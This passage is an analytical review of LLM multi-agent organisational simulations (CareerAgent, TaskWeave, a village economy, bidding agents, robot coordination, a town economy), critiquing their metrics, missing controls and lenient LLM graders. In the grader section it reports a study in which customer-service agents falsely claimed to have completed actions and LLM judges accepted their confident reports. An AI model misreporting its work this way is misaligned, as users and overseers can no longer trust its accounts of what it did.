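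The same applies to the researchers' analysis of the work network. They linked any two members who had worked on the same task during the eight weeks and weighted the links by workload. Small communities formed around core members, and competent members were more central on all seven measures, including PageRank, which gives people higher scores when their connections are well connected. Zhu and colleagues conclude that competent members come to hold important positions even though holacracy has no fixed roles.

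The network is a better candidate for an emergent result than stress, because a cluster is a different kind of thing from an individual's competence. But the LLM could see everyone's competence when it chose the teams, and the teams determined the links. If it preferred competent people, that preference came from the prompt or from its training. An instruction in the prompt would make the result partly imposed, while a tendency from training would be an assumption that the modellers did not write and could not inspect.

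The clusters may not need differences in competence. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, by Skyrms and Pemantle, simulates ten identical agents who each visit one other agent per round. Every agent starts with a weight of 1 for each of the other nine and adds 1 to an agent's weight after visiting it. The chance of visiting an agent is that agent's share of the total weight, so it rises from 1/9 to 2/10 after one visit and 3/11 after two in a row. Early chance visits therefore make repeat visits more likely. In one run of 1,000 rounds, an agent ended up visiting another more than half the time, and the pattern was different in every run.

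CareerAgent's trust rule also reinforces past partnerships, so it could produce close groups by itself, with competence mainly affecting who ends up at their centre. The rule could also keep groups from forming, since the network always became uniform when Skyrms and Pemantle made every visit a punishment instead of a reward. CareerAgent raises trust after good results and lowers it after poor ones, so its tendency to form groups depends on the size and frequency of each kind of change, which Zhu and colleagues do not report. Running the simulation with the trust matrix frozen, and again with competence hidden from the LLM that picks the teams, would separate the effect of the trust rule from that of competence.

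Without those ablations, the finding that competent members become central holds only for this simulation and its unnamed underlying model. It is still a useful hypothesis, because work and influence could gather around a few people even after a company removes its managers.

### No real company to compare with

All 36 simulated companies were holacracies. Zhu and colleagues simulated no companies with managers for comparison, so even a result free of the problems above could not be attributed to holacracy. They also did not compare the simulation with data from a real company.

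Weirauch and colleagues surveyed 95 employees of holacratic companies in Switzerland and Germany and compared their working conditions with those of a matched group from traditional companies. The holacracy employees felt more appreciated (an average score of 5.33 against 4.14) and reported slightly fewer tasks they considered unnecessary or unreasonable (2.49 against 2.78). CareerAgent has no equivalent of these measures, but a similar survey could include stress and competence.

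The simulation also leaves out a problem raised in research on real companies, which is that employees may not use the authority they are given. Valkiainen (2026), in *Enabling Human Flourishing and Organizational Antifragility Through Unlearning the Learned Helplessness*, argues that people accustomed to hierarchy may have to learn to act without a boss's permission. CareerAgent's members plan their own work from the first week because the harness prompts the LLM for a plan. Zhu and colleagues cite the many failed attempts at holacracy as a reason for building the simulation, but a company whose members all plan their own work from the start cannot fail in the way Valkiainen describes.

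They nevertheless suggest that their results can guide managers in adjusting a company's structure. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that simulations need modest evidence of robustness when used to explore possibilities, more when used to explain a mechanism, and the most when used to recommend interventions, as in this case. In their experiment, agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Changing only the format of an agent's persona, not its meaning, shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, across 30 runs per condition, and by 1 point with another model.

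CareerAgent also describes its members to the LLM in writing, and Zhu and colleagues did not report results for other wordings or underlying models. The 36 runs include nine for each combination of average competences, so the company-level results are unlikely to come from a single unusual run, but they are still exploratory by Ye and colleagues' standard.

The hypothesis about central members would be fairly easy to test in a real holacracy. The constitution requires people to keep written lists of their projects and requires each circle's secretary to publish the outputs of its tactical meetings. With a company's permission, researchers could use these records to reconstruct who worked with whom each week and check whether competent employees moved toward the centre.

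## A software company simulated for a year: TaskWeave

CareerAgent measured each task by the hours members spent on it, so it made no difference whether a task built on earlier work. Most work in a real company does build on earlier work: an advertising budget depends on a yearly target, and nobody can review a campaign without its results. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications simulate a company for a year using TaskWeave, a framework they designed to preserve these connections. They worry that LLM agents can produce sensible output at every step while gradually losing track of who is responsible for what, which plan a task came from and what colleagues have already done. They call this the "long-horizon organizational coherence problem" and treat it mainly as a problem of memory.

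TaskWeave's main test case, Company A, sells software by subscription. It has 15 agents in three tiers (a boss, managers and workers) and three departments (Technology, Marketing and Strategy). Eleven agents are workers, with jobs ranging from backend engineer to HR. The company plans by year, quarter, month and week. The researchers ran it with six underlying models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Simulating a full year with GPT-4o-mini cost $17.84.

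### Who can give work to whom

TaskWeave first turns a description of the company into a set of agents, each with a personal profile and a role. Antonio McDonald, the data analyst, has a degree in data analytics, a list of skills, and instructions to balance technical depth with timely delivery.

TaskWeave also builds a delegation graph, a network whose links record who may pass work to whom. Some links join neighbouring tiers, such as a manager and a worker, and others join agents in different departments. When an agent hands out a task, TaskWeave considers only the agents it has a link to. The code enforces this limit, so an agent cannot get around it through conversation.

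### The planning cycle

For each planning unit, TaskWeave stores the plan, the resulting tasks and a summary of how they went. Each record also points to its parent, so a weekly plan leads back through the month and quarter to the year. TaskWeave turns a monthly plan into a weekly one in four steps called Formulate, Partition, Diagnose and Align.

1. It writes a weekly plan based on the monthly plan, the latest summary of results and the description of the company.
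2. It splits the weekly plan into tasks that it can pass down the delegation graph.
3. Once agents have done the tasks, it summarises the results, including any blockers and departures from the plan.
4. It revises the weekly plan in light of that summary.

The summaries are then used to update the plans above. Planning units with the same parent can also adjust to each other, for example by moving a deadline or renegotiating a budget. Both kinds of update are done by prompting the LLM, so the renegotiated budgets add up only if the LLM's output is consistent.

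### From a yearly goal to a subtask

Suppose Company A's goal for the year is to win more paying customers. The plan for one quarter might then be to get better leads from online advertising, and a monthly plan might assign this to the marketing manager. This goal and these plans are illustrations, but TaskWeave generated the task that follows from them, "Refine SEM Targeting Strategy". SEM is search engine marketing, or paid advertising in search results. According to the task's background section, the last campaign brought in more visitors, but too few became customers because the targeting was too broad. The task is to focus on regions where visitors are more likely to buy and to simulate at least 100 variations of the search keywords.

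TaskWeave breaks a task like this into subtasks and attaches a query to each one for what the agent needs to know before starting. For a subtask on choosing regions, the query might be for conversion rates from the last campaign. TaskWeave looks for the answer in a pool of all the company's earlier results and can also use outside tools such as a database.

It then assigns the subtask to

a* = the agent a with the highest match(a, subtask), among agents in the target tier whom the delegator has a link to

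where match measures how well the agent's role description fits the subtask. If the backend engineer scores 0.8 and the data analyst 0.7, but the marketing manager has no link to the engineer, the analyst gets the work.

TaskWeave merges the analyst's result with those of the other subtasks, then adds it to the pool with a record of who produced it and which earlier results they used. Fifty other tasks relied on the SEM targeting task, and 103 relied on keyword research for an SEM campaign, the most heavily used task of the year.

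The assignment formula doesn't include workload, so an agent whose role description fits many subtasks will keep getting them. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), a simulated company that generates realistic corporate documents, accounts for workload indirectly. It multiplies an engineer's fit for a ticket by (1 − stress/100), and by further factors for the engineer's position in the social network and previous work on the ticket. If those other factors are equal, an engineer with a fit of 1.4 and a stress level of 60 scores 0.56 and loses to a colleague with a fit of 1.0 and a stress level of 20, who scores 0.80. OrgForge also assigns all the tickets together, choosing the combination with the highest total score.

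### The workload test

The researchers first tested whether work spread across the company's roles or piled up on a few of them. An expert with more than eight years of management experience in IT companies specified how much of the work each of the 11 worker roles should do. The product manager, marketing specialist and data analyst were each to get 15%, for example, and the frontend engineer 5%. The researchers then compared this expected spread with the actual one using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

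D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is role i's actual share of the tasks and qᵢ is its expected share. D is zero when the actual and expected shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

In a company with three roles and expected shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, actual shares of 70%, 20% and 10% give D = 0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.2 ln(0.67) + 0.1 ln(0.5), which is about 0.09. Actual shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give a D of about 0.37. At Company A, D would be about 1.9 if the marketing specialist did everything.

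Gemini and DeepSeek used more of the roles and came closer to the expert's spread, while GLM-4-Flash, a weaker model, kept giving work to the same few roles. The researchers conclude that organisational structure guides delegation but that the underlying model determines whether the roles get used. The test supports only the claim about the model, because the researchers changed the model but not the structure. They could have tested the claim about structure by running the company with a delegation graph that linked everyone to everyone.

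KL divergence also only counts tasks, so D could be zero even if the frontend engineer wrote the advertisements and the marketing specialist wrote the code. The expected spread is one expert's design for an imaginary company, which the researchers present as one realistic configuration. A low divergence therefore means that the simulated spread of tasks resembles this expert's design.

Of the ten tasks that other tasks relied on most, nine are about marketing and none is about writing software, which suggests that something went wrong. Two of them, "Launch PriGen Referral Rewards Program" and "Launch Incentivized Referral Program" (PriGen is the company's name in the prompts), may be separate schemes, or the company may have launched the same one twice. The workload test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

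### How much of the plan got done

To measure whether planned work was completed, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each monthly and weekly plan into a checklist. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini then judged from the company's documents whether each item was complete. Unfinished items stayed on the list for a limited time, which was four weeks for weekly plans. Each tested model therefore has one score for items completed on time and another for items completed eventually.

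| Underlying model | Monthly, on time | Monthly, eventually | Weekly, on time | Weekly, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.9% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7% | 91.4% | 71.4% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.2% | 82.0% | 78.9% | 92.6% |
| Moonshot-v1-8K | 71.0% | 83.8% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GLM-4-Flash | no usable plans | no usable plans | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no usable plans | no usable plans | no usable plans | no usable plans |

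The clearest result is that the two models at the bottom of the table did not produce plans structured enough to grade. The differences among the top models are much less certain. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o-mini on monthly items completed eventually is 1.3 percentage points, or about five items in a year at roughly 30 a month, and the researchers do not report how much the scores vary between runs. All six models were also well behind the best available in 2026. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), for example, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

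The researchers later simulated a financial company, a factory and a government agency of around 100 agents for a month each. Completion rates were between 82% and 88%.

### A generous grader

These percentages depend on what counts as complete. Under the grading prompt, an item is complete if its goal was "initiated or achieved", if indirect outcomes fulfil its intent, or if partial work clearly contributes to it. An item is incomplete only if there is no meaningful evidence of progress. So Gemini's 92.7% is closer to the share of items that the company at least started than to the share it finished. The percentages are also measured against the company's own plan, and an unambitious plan is easier to complete.

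Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *CORPGEN*. They gave simulated office workers running on GPT-5.1 a session of 46 office tasks and mainly compared the resulting files with reference versions. Their best system for that session completed 17% of the tasks. The tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that TaskWeave's true completion rate is near 17%, but it does show that agents can make "some progress" and still be far from producing a correct spreadsheet.

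LLM graders can also mistake a confident report for a finished job. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents whose claims could be checked against a database. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. LLM judges were poor at spotting this, largely because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success. The best judge scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TaskWeave's graders work from summaries and output files that the simulated company itself wrote, with no database to check them against.

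Seeing the output files probably makes judgements more reliable. In preliminary experiments, Jaye and colleagues found that judgements based on output files agreed with human ones about 90% of the time, against about 40% for judgements based on records of the agent's actions. But a report on a referral programme shows only that the agent wrote it, not that the programme exists.

Another possible problem is that Gemini and GPT models graded companies that ran on Gemini and GPT models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers, and found that each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from judges of other families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a similar bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Choosing between two answers is different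 from grading against a checklist, so the size of any bias in TaskWeave is unknown. But a bias of a few points would be enough to change the order of the top models.

The researchers reviewed a random 10% of the graded items by hand and would have regraded everything if they had disagreed with more than 10% of the verdicts. They don't report the disagreement rate, or whether the human reviewers used the same lenient definition of complete. They do report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.88 over 100 repeated samples. That is high, but the grading could still be consistently too generous.

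In another check, they removed documents such as status summaries from what the graders could see, and the completion rate fell by about 50%. They take this to confirm that the graders need comprehensive context. It also means a company's score depends heavily on how well it documents its work.

### Missing comparisons

The abstract describes a comparison with other frameworks on organisational coherence, but none of the others ran the full year, and most don't support that kind of simulation. The researchers instead gave TaskWeave and six other frameworks, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, the same 26 tasks in a single stage, and counted how much commercially or personally sensitive text each produced. (Such text is useful for training software that detects leaks.) TaskWeave produced 643 sensitive passages with an average of 5.6 LLM calls, the fewest calls of any framework. Magentic-One produced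 1,538, but took 31 calls and about 14 times as many tokens. This is good evidence that TaskWeave generates such text efficiently, but the test doesn't measure whether it is better at keeping a company coherent.

The researchers also didn't ablate TaskWeave itself. They argue that removing one component at a time doesn't suit a system with such closely connected parts. But they could have replaced parts, for example by giving agents random earlier results instead of relevant ones, or skipped the revision step. At $17.84 per simulated year, 20 extra runs with GPT-4o-mini would have cost about $360. Jaye and colleagues added the components of a similarly interconnected system one at a time. The basic agent completed two of the 46 tasks. Adding a layer for planning and managing context raised this to four, extra planning tools didn't change it, and reusing records of successful work raised it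 to seven.

The lack of an ablation matters because the researchers' main conclusion is that structured memory is "a key mechanism" for simulating organisations reliably. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a 52-week simulation that finished even with its layered memory switched off, although the run did not test whether the agents' behaviour suffered.

Other studies suggest that the value of memory depends on the kind of coordination. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), cites an experiment on tasks spread over several interdependent sessions. Completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent with active memory was replaced by one that only had a long prompt. This resembles TaskWeave's situation, where a task in June may need a result from March. *DPBench* (2026) tested five agents that needed the same resources at the same moment. They deadlocked, meaning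 that none could proceed, in 90% of runs without memory, 85% when they could remember the last three steps, and 90% when they could remember the last five. With 20 runs per memory condition, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but remembering the past doesn't obviously help agents that have to guess what others are about to do.

A single pool for the whole company may not be the best design either. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), teams of coding agents learned more over time when each agent kept its own memory than when they shared one. The researchers' explanation is that a procedure learned in one role can mislead an agent in another. TaskWeave's pool holds results more than procedures, and an analyst needs to see the campaign's results, so a company may want its agents to share results but keep their own procedures.

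### What coherence can stand in for

Company A could be coherent and still be wrong. Flynt showed this on a small scale by having an LLM write five kinds of document about each of ten technical incidents. The documents agreed better on names and components when the LLM saw the earlier ones while writing the next than when it wrote each separately, with scores of 0.85 and 0.65. But they were hardly more faithful to the facts of the incident (0.54 against 0.53). When an early document contained an invented cause, the later ones repeated it.

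TaskWeave's lookup of earlier results carries the same risk. The SEM targeting task required the agent to generate synthetic data on keyword performance, and 50 other tasks relied on that task. Company A's marketing strategy may have followed logically from numbers that an LLM made up. Flynt's solution in OrgForge was to have ordinary code keep the facts, such as who owns a ticket or what caused an outage, and use the LLM only to write about them.

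This doesn't matter for some purposes. Someone testing privacy software on a year of fictional company documents needs the documents to refer to each other sensibly, and coherence is a reasonable measure of that. Coherence is also a minimum requirement for studying how an organisation behaves, because if the agents lose track of the company's goals, the simulation can't show what pursuing them leads to.

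The year-long simulation can't show whether the company is doing well, because nothing in it makes customers respond to better advertising. The researchers leave market signals to future work. Companies in two other simulations do face consequences, so an agent could carry out its plan in full and still fail. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a startup for 500 days in a noisy market that it can only partly observe. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, a lending company starts with $15 million in cash and has to get through 11 years of booms and recessions, and the researchers compare the models with a human baseline.

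Coherence isn't a measure of realism either. The researchers say that TaskWeave is not a replica of any particular firm, and that they judge realism by whether the simulation shows meaningful organisational behaviour. But real companies abandon goals, duplicate work and forget earlier decisions. For studying these failures, a simulated company that eventually gets to 93% of its monthly plans might be too coherent. Deciding how much incoherence is realistic would require records from real firms, such as the event logs that some modellers have used to test their simulations.

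## Dividing work without a manager

CareerAgent assigns work through an LLM that picks teams, and TaskWeave does it through a matching formula. Other simulations let agents choose their own work. If a division of labour then appears, it could come from the LLM or from the rules around it. Finding out which usually requires a control, such as a version in which a simple coded rule makes the choices instead of the LLM.

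### A village that learns by doing

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village to study the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong's description of rural society as circles of obligation around each person, strong toward family and weaker with distance. The village has 18 agents, 12 in two families of six and 6 without relatives, and the simulation runs for 30 rounds. The village produces three resources, A, B and C, and each agent has a fixed, randomly drawn preference for each one.

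At the start of a round, code groups the agents into communities, and agents who feel close to each other are more likely to end up together. Members make short speeches and propose how they and up to three others should spend their time. Nobody has to follow a proposal. Each agent then splits one unit of labour among the three resources, and its output of each is

output = labour × log(1 + skill)

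The community pools what it has made and shares it out according to members' preferences, regardless of who produced how much. Skills then change by a simple learning rule:

new skill = old skill + labour

If an agent has a skill of 2 in resource A and spends 0.6 of its labour on A, its skill in A is 2.6 in the next round. In the equal-skills condition, every agent starts at 2 in all three resources. In the complementary condition, each group starts at 4 in a different resource and at 1 in the other two.

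The social mechanism runs after production. From each agent's point of view, the LLM rates the other agents' actions on scales such as helpfulness and respectfulness. It turns these ratings into a moral judgement of each agent, then updates a score from 1 to 5 for how close the rating agent feels to everyone else. These scores influence the next round's communities and appear in the prompts for the agent's plans.

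Ji and colleagues measured specialisation with a "lock-in" score. In five runs per condition using DeepSeek-V3, the score reached 0.972 when agents had equal skills and 0.985 when their skills were complementary, then levelled off. They take this as evidence that a stable division of labour emerged without central coordination.

### What the lock-in score measures

Lock-in is a cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers regardless of how large the numbers are. For lists without negative numbers, it is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when no entry is positive in both lists. Ji and colleagues formally define the score as a comparison of an agent's preferences with its skills, but their justification for using it compares the agent's labour with its skills.

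Neither version measures specialisation. Suppose an agent wants 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, starts with a skill of 2 in each, and divides its labour the same way in all 30 rounds.

| How the agent works | Final skills (A, B, C) | Preferences against skills | Labour against skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on A | 32, 2, 2 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
| 60% A, 30% B, 10% C | 20, 11, 5 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Equally on all three | 12, 12, 12 | 0.851 | 1.000 |

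When the score compares preferences with skills, an agent scores highest by producing what it would like to consume, as a self-sufficient household does. This is close to the opposite of a division of labour. When the score compares labour with skills, a generalist gets a perfect score and a full-time specialist scores slightly lower. A score of 0.972 could therefore come from a village where everyone makes a bit of everything.

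The learning rule nearly guarantees a high score for labour against skills. An agent's skills are its starting skills plus all its past labour, so if it keeps dividing its time the same way, its skills end up in nearly the same proportions. The rule also explains much of the levelling off. By round 30 an agent's skills add up to 36, and another round adds only 1, so their proportions barely change.

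The rule rewards concentrating on one resource but doesn't guarantee that any agent will do so. After 30 rounds, the agent that worked only on A would produce about 36% more per round than the one that split its time equally. To test whether the agents responded to this incentive, Ji and colleagues could have reported how the agents spent their time, as the modellers of the ant colony did. They define a suitable measure, how unevenly an agent divides its labour in the last fifth of the rounds, but they base their claim about specialisation on lock-in.

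### Removing the social mechanism

The ablations show that lock-in doesn't depend on feelings or moral judgements. When Ji and colleagues removed the whole social mechanism, the score with DeepSeek-V3 and equal skills rose from 0.971 to 0.979. They conclude that stable specialisation is largely native to the LLM. But both versions included the learning rule, and the prompts gave the LLM each agent's preferences and skills, so the comparison can't separate the LLM's effect from the rule's. A village of coded agents that always worked in proportion to their own preferences would score about 0.997 on the formal definition, higher than any of the LLM villages.

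Results with other underlying models also raise doubts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, lock-in was 0.833 with or without the social mechanism, which Ji and colleagues count as support for specialisation. But agents with equal skills in all three resources would have an average lock-in of about 0.84 under the formal definition, because their preferences are random, so the Gemini score may reflect no specialisation. The figures for GPT-4o-mini match those for DeepSeek-V3 to three decimal places on lock-in, coordination and authority. Two different models are unlikely to produce such similar results, so the table probably contains a copying error.

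The social mechanism affected who tried to organise whom. Without it, the share of proposals that went from one family to the other fell from 6.9% to 0.7%, and agents' influence over each other's labour fell by 70%. This is better evidence of a social effect than lock-in is, although the modellers had assigned the families and the initial closeness scores.

Ji and colleagues also say that the social mechanism improved coordination within groups, but they treat a lower coordination score as better. Their formula compares each agent's labour with the group's average proposal, so a higher score should mean closer agreement. By that formula, groups coordinated better without the mechanism (0.477) than with it (0.410).

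### Sorting without a skill rule

Some experiments have no skill rule, so they show more clearly what the LLM does by itself. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), agents chose their own role for each task. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, so unlike the ants, they didn't settle into lasting jobs.

The agents did divide up the roles within a task when they could see what earlier agents had produced. In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, an LLM judge scored the work at 0.724 when the agents took turns and could read that output, and at 0.503 when they all chose at once with only a history of roles from previous tasks. Dochkina attributes the lower score to agents duplicating each other's roles. Both setups used the same model, and the one with a turn-taking rule scored 44% higher.

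Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) put LLMs in a group chat to plan a project without assigned roles, and compared how often each one did things such as taking the lead or agreeing with others. The average cosine similarity between their behavior profiles was 0.85 in groups of copies of one model and 0.56 in groups of different models. With an empty system prompt (the standing instructions), similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.89. These differences are in conversation rather than in tasks, but they suggest that in a village of 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3, most lasting differences between agents come from their prompts.

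Lasting roles can appear when the model itself is trained. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents trained on Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. The agents had no role labels, but three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three others cleaned and ate none, and the seventh barely moved.

The same researchers ran each agent alone to test whether a successful team was really coordinating. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, two trained agents earned a high reward together, but each could also cook and deliver dishes alone. In another layout, the pair averaged 7.57 deliveries, and neither agent could make any alone.

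### Bidding for work

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, built a modern version of the contract net protocol with 20 GPT-4 agents. In each of 50 rounds, the system announces five household tasks, each of which needs two to four skills from a list of ten. Each agent has a level between 0 and 1 for every skill and declares those at 0.4 or above. It bids on a task only if its expected utility is above zero:

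U = π × R − β × ℓ − γ × m

Here π is the agent's chance of getting the task, R is the reward, ℓ is the number of jobs the agent already has, and m is the mismatch between its declared skills and the required ones. The constants β and γ set the weights of overload and mismatch. Another formula gives π, which is higher for agents with matching skills, a good reputation and few jobs.

Qi and colleagues don't give values for R, β or γ, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. The task is to pick up a knife and put it on the stove, which needs object recognition, grasping and navigation. An agent with one job already declares object recognition, grasping and task planning. Its mismatch is 2, because it lacks navigation and has a planning skill that the task doesn't need. With R = 60, π = 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 2,

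U = 0.1 × 60 − 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 1

and the agent bids. If it already had two jobs, U would be 0 even with the same π, and it wouldn't bid.

Qi and colleagues describe m as the number of required skills that an agent lacks, but their formula also counts skills that the agent has and the task doesn't need. This discourages versatile agents from bidding on simple tasks. For example, an agent with all three required skills and four others would have a mismatch of 4 and a utility of −3, so it wouldn't bid. The formula also treats π as a probability, although the system gives the task to the agent with the highest π.

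The system records bids and reputations on a blockchain so that outsiders can check them. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, apply the allocation formula, but an ordinary server running the same formula would choose the same agents.

Agents bid on 92% of opportunities in round 1, 72.9% by round 20 and 55% from round 40 onwards. Over the 50 rounds, the success rate rose from 80% to 94%. Qi and colleagues interpret the drop in bidding as a learned strategy. But the formula determines when an agent bids, and average workload rose from 2.10 to 2.88 jobs, which lowers utility directly. The simulation also draws each task's success at random, with a probability that depends on skill match and workload. GPT-4 therefore seems to have had little influence on either trend.

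### Did the bidders specialise?

By round 50, four agents were strongest in spatial reasoning and three in task planning. Qi and colleagues describe this as self-organised expertise. But with 20 agents and ten skills, an average of two agents would be strongest in each skill. If each agent's strongest skill were random, four or more agents would be strongest in the same skill over 80% of the time.

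Their other measure, entropy, leads to the same conclusion. It measures how evenly an agent's ability is spread across the ten skills, and would be 3.32 bits if all ten were equal. The average was 2.31 bits at the start and 2.315 at the end, so the agents became no more specialised. Qi and colleagues say in this part of the paper that the agents remained generalists.

The agents also had few chances to learn. The system assigned 250 tasks over the whole simulation, an average of 12.5 per agent. With about three skills per task, each skill of each agent was updated only about four times. The learning rule is also different from the village's:

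new level = μ × old level + (1 − μ) × score on the task

where μ is between 0 and 1. This moves a skill toward the agent's latest score, so practice can lower it as well as raise it. In the village, by contrast, practice always increases skill. Qi and colleagues did not compare their system with a simpler one, such as giving each task to the best-matched agent with the fewest jobs.

### Two robots, one goal

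Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, used simple rules as controls. They placed two to six simulated robots on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles and as many goals as robots, and counted the steps until every robot had reached a different goal. Each robot's LLM ranked the goals using a description of the map and a table of distances, and the robots exchanged rankings once. Ordinary code moved the robots along the shortest paths.

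When several robots chose the same goal or tried to enter the same cell, each robot's copy of the LLM independently named the robot that should have it. If all the copies named the same robot, that robot got the goal or cell. Otherwise, the robots waited a step and tried again. If the copies disagreed a second time, code picked a winner at random.

In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team finishes in 5 steps if robot 2 goes to G and robot 1 to H, but needs 8 if they swap goals. The control rule always favours the lowest-numbered robot, so robot 1 gets G and the team takes 8 steps.

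The researchers ran seven small open models on 100 maps, with five trials per map, which produced 8,511 conflicts.

| Underlying model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps, lowest-number rule | Steps, LLM decides | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 | 2.76 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 | 1.44 |
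| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 | 0.90 |

The LLM decisions beat the lowest-number rule with every model, and both versions started from the same rankings, so the saving comes from how they settled conflicts. But the lowest-number rule ignores distance, while the LLM's prompt lists the cost to each robot and the payoff to the team. Choosing well only requires picking the option with the best payoff, which a few lines of code could do, breaking ties by number so that every robot agrees. Without a comparison against that code, it is unclear whether the LLM added anything beyond using the distances.

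The agreement rates still show that some models managed this simple comparison much more reliably than others. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 60.6% is not far above the 50% that two robots would reach by guessing. However, the robots in each trial ran the same model at temperature 0 with nearly identical prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether robots running different models would agree.

The greedy baseline was harder to beat. It sends each robot toward its nearest goal, settles ties by number and uses no LLM, and it took an average of 16.11 steps. Both Llama models were slower even when the LLM settled the conflicts. Under the lowest-number rule, Qwen and Ministral were slower too, so the rankings from four of the seven models did worse than the baseline. Qwen's rankings caused 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as either Gemma model's. Qwen's copies then agreed on how to settle most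 of them, which explains why it gained the most from LLM decisions.

The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps on average. There are only 720 ways to assign six goals to six robots, one each, and every robot has the full map, so each could check them all and reach the same answer without communicating. The experiment is better read as a test of whether LLMs make compatible choices than as a case for using them to assign goals. That ability could be more useful where it is hard to quantify how good each assignment is.

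### When prices should do the sorting

Market economies divide up much of their work through prices, without a manager. When demand rises, busy firms can charge more and offer higher wages, which attracts workers. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) presents a simulation in which each step of this process can be traced. It has 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. Some agents own businesses and can set prices and pay wages. The code accounts for every rupee, so money can't appear or vanish unnoticed.

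The researchers compared runs averaging 0.5 tourist arrivals per hour with runs averaging 6. Each run lasted two simulated weeks and used Qwen3.8-27B as the underlying model.

| | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
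| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | no significant change |

With twelve times as many tourists, revenue was 4.62 times as high, but wages and prices hardly changed. Wages' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%, and the businesses kept the rest. The price signal that might have drawn agents to the busiest businesses therefore never appeared.

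Both the environment and the LLM may explain why prices and wages didn't move. Menu prices stay the same unless an owner changes them, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 tool calls per run. Regmi and colleagues say that prices are sticky partly by construction and that they haven't separated the two causes. They suggest reminding owners in the prompt that they can raise wages when a shift sells out. Another control would be a coded owner that raises its price by a fixed percentage after a busy day. If the coded owners' prices and wages rose with demand, that would suggest the LLM's choices had kept them from moving.

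Agents also spent little of the money they received directly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of it at the end of the two weeks. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, compared with 20% to 50% for human households. Agents could hardly organise themselves through conversation either. The platform limited how many conversations an agent could have at once, and 97% of invitations to talk failed.

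Switching the model to gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared, and median wealth fell by 22.9%. Agents running on that model also failed at economic actions such as buying food about twice as often, so some of the change may come from failed actions rather than different choices. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, but the test used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed a modest one. The researchers compared low and high tourism only with Qwen, so it is unknown whether owners running on another model would have changed their prices.

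The length of the runs may also matter. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation fell to 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks, so the ranking was slowly changing. The comparison of tourist numbers stopped at two weeks, and many real cafés would also keep their menus and wages unchanged for that long.

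## A search-and-rescue team compared with human teams: VirT-Lab

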